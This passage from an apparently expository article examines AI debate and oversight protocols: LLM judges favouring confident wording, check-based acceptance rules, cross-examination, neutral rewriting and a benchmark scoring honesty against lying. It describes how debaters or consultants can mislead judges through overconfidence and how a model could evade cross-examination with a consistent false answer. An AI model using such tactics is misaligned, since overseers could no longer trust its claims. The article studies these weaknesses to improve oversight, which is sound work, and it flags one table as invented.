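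Giving judges explicit criteria is easier, but this alone doesn't seem to remove the preference for confident wording. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested this on 504 research papers submitted to a major AI conference. They wrote a confident and a hedged version of each paper without changing its scientific content. Six models then reviewed each version separately under standard conference instructions, scoring soundness, significance, evidence and clarity.

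All six models favoured the confident versions. The two versions often tied, but the confident one received the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as the hedged one did, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version of 21% of the papers, and only the hedged version of 3%. Different instructions didn't change the pattern in preliminary tests.

These reviewers are newer than most of the judges in earlier tests, so the penalty for hedging hasn't disappeared as models have improved. As in those tests, hedging lowered scores more consistently than confidence raised them. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions above them. In further tests on three of the models, adding hedges to confident papers lowered their scores every time, while removing emphatic words had less effect.

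However, the hedges didn't reflect real doubt. The hedged versions contained about nine times as many hedges as the originals and were somewhat less faithful to the original claims than the confident versions, according to an automatic check. Some reviewers may reasonably have assumed that a weaker claim meant a weaker result.

Telling judges to be suspicious can backfire. Elasky and colleagues' usual prompt told judges to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased and demand a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. Removing these instructions, along with advice to accept when in doubt, raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score in consultancy by 8.2 points and barely changed it in debate. This cut debate's measured advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the usual prompt, the judge sometimes overruled two debaters who agreed on a correct answer,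 because it invented a counterexample and made arithmetic mistakes while checking it.

The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores. Formatting may explain part of the drop, since software could read only 87% of the model's debate verdicts, down from over 99%. Developers therefore have to test instructions on the judge they plan to use.

Judges may resist a biased debater better by looking for faults in the reasoning than by looking for bias. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories, the 13 judges who mentioned bias sided with the biased debater about as often as other judges did. The 19 who named a flaw in the reasoning sided with that debater less often, but both groups were small.

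### Accepting only what passes a check

A stricter rule would ignore the speeches unless they lead to something the judge can test. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose such a rule for a person reviewing a single model's claim. The person accepts the claim after enough checks pass, and rejects it as soon as one fails or time runs out. Explanations can suggest what to check, but they don't count as evidence.

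Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim. For example, if a model claims that a conference timetable has no clashes, the organiser can compare randomly chosen entries with the room bookings. If every check has at least a 10% chance of exposing a false claim, that claim has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 checks (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

Each extra check is another chance to reject a correct timetable, even when there is plenty of time. If the organiser mistakenly fails 1% of sound entries, a correct timetable passes all 29 checks only about 75% of the time. A tired reviewer makes more mistakes, so a longer review can be less reliable.

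A confident tone gives no advantage under this rule unless it affects how carefully the person checks. Zhang and colleagues proved limits on both kinds of error but haven't tested the method on people. In simulations where one model checked another, the answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. The rule also works only for questions that break down into checks with known error rates. A traffic engineer can check individual crash records, but no set of random checks has a known chance of exposing a false claim about what caused the fall in deaths.

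### Changing what the judge reads

Cross-examination would make it harder for a debater to adapt its story as the debate goes on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask it whether a statement is true or false. The answer then becomes part of the main debate.

In the speed-limit debate, the debater for A might argue that driving hardly fell. A fresh copy of the same model, asked whether people drove less that year, might answer yes, because nothing in its context shows that this answer weakens the case for A. The judge would then see the contradiction.

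The case for cross-examination in that paper is theoretical. With perfect play, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Real debaters fall far short of perfect play. A model could also evade cross-examination by learning to give the same false answer every time. A question that allows only "true" or "false" doesn't let a debater say that it is 70% sure, so this version would catch contradictions more readily than overconfidence. Asking for a probability would be a natural extension.

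Verified quotations are simpler, and several debate experiments already use them. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best when debaters could only quote the source. This suggests that removing debaters' own rhetoric can help, at least when the judge can't read the source.

Software that checks quotations could also stop a critic from misquoting a solution, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did with a weakened judge. The software can't check whether a genuine quotation supports the conclusion, and a debater can still quote selectively. It is also little help on questions whose evidence isn't in a text.

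Length limits in training kept Kenton and colleagues' critic from winning just by writing more, but they also left it less room to explain subtle mistakes.

Rewriting both speeches in the same neutral tone before the judge reads them should remove emphatic wording without limiting what debaters can say. The nearest evidence comes from *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote 500 consumer complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, such as those of younger or older writers with more or less education. GPT-4o-mini and a second decision model, Jev, then each chose a remedy for every version.

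When a model first rewrote every version in one plain style, GPT-4o-mini's preference for college-educated writing fell by 94% and its preference for richer writers' style fell by 87%. It still responded to important facts about as strongly as before. But with Jev, two of the preferences reversed. The rewriting also didn't make decisions on individual complaints clearly more consistent, perhaps because each rewrite introduced new wording that could change the decision.

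Neutral rewriting may also change the evidence. At least one of two model auditors flagged a change to an important fact in 6.5% of the rewrites, though both flagged one in only 0.2%.

Priest didn't test debates, and the differences in style weren't mainly about confidence. The rewriter also had instructions to preserve how certain each claim was. In a debate, it would turn "There is no serious doubt about it" into a calmer claim of near certainty, which is just as overconfident. If it instead removed every indication of certainty, the judge would also lose honest statements of doubt. Neutral rewriting could therefore reduce the advantage of emphatic wording, but it can't correct overconfident claims.

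### Measuring what overconfidence earns

To compare these designs, developers need to know what each one rewards. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, devised the measure mentioned earlier. They run a protocol twice on each question, with a model arguing for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other. The measure is the difference between the two rewards.

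Judge accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a judge always believes a model that chooses the right answer 90% of the time. The judge is 90% accurate, but the model would earn just as much by lying. The difference in reward between honesty and lying is zero, which correctly shows that the judge provides no oversight.

The earlier example used logarithms, but the version based on the Brier score simplifies to 2(*p* − *r*). Here *p* is the judge's probability for the right answer when the model argues for it, and *r* is the judge's probability for the wrong answer when the model argues for that. A perfect protocol scores 2. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate sessions.

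Sudhir and colleagues used the Brier version in a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini judged, and stronger models argued, some with a calculator.

| Protocol | Extra reward for arguing for the right answer |
|---|---|
| Judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scored highest, but a judge deciding alone reached most of that score. Consultancy scored far lower than a single argument, apparently because talking with the judge gave the consultant more chances to mislead it.

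The same method could compare a calibrated debater with an overconfident one. Both would argue for the same answer with the same facts, differing only in their stated confidence. The new measure would be the calibrated debater's average reward minus the overconfident one's. A positive result would mean the protocol rewards debaters for being honest about their uncertainty.

The questions would need evidence that supports a known probability, such as 70%. Researchers would also need overconfident speeches that differ from the calibrated ones only in confidence. They could adapt a method from *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which instructs a model to make a scientific sentence claim more than its evidence supports while keeping the facts, tone and approximate length the same.

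It would help to run the comparison twice, once with the opponent's speeches fixed and once with an opponent who can respond. These invented results, which use the judge's final probability as the reward, show why.

| Opponent | Calibrated debater | Overconfident debater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same speeches to both | 0.62 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| Can respond to overclaiming | 0.60 | 0.57 | +0.03 |

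The judge rewards overconfidence in the top row, but in the bottom row the opponent reduces that reward enough that honesty earns more. If both rows were negative, the opponent wouldn't be solving the problem, however accurate the verdicts were.

Researchers should report results separately for debaters with the stronger and the weaker case. A debater for B who admits that B has only a 30% chance of being correct gives the judge a good reason to favour A. Even an excellent judge would therefore give that debater a lower reward than one who hid the weakness. A penalty for admitting doubt in the weaker case would come from rewarding debaters for how strongly the judge believes their answer, so a better judge wouldn't remove it.

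An evasive speech would be a useful third comparison, because a judge that rewards every expression of doubt could seem reliable if the only comparison were with an overconfident debater. The test would still measure only how well models score when researchers tell them how to behave. Training might produce a kind of overconfidence that judges reward more than the kind the researchers described.
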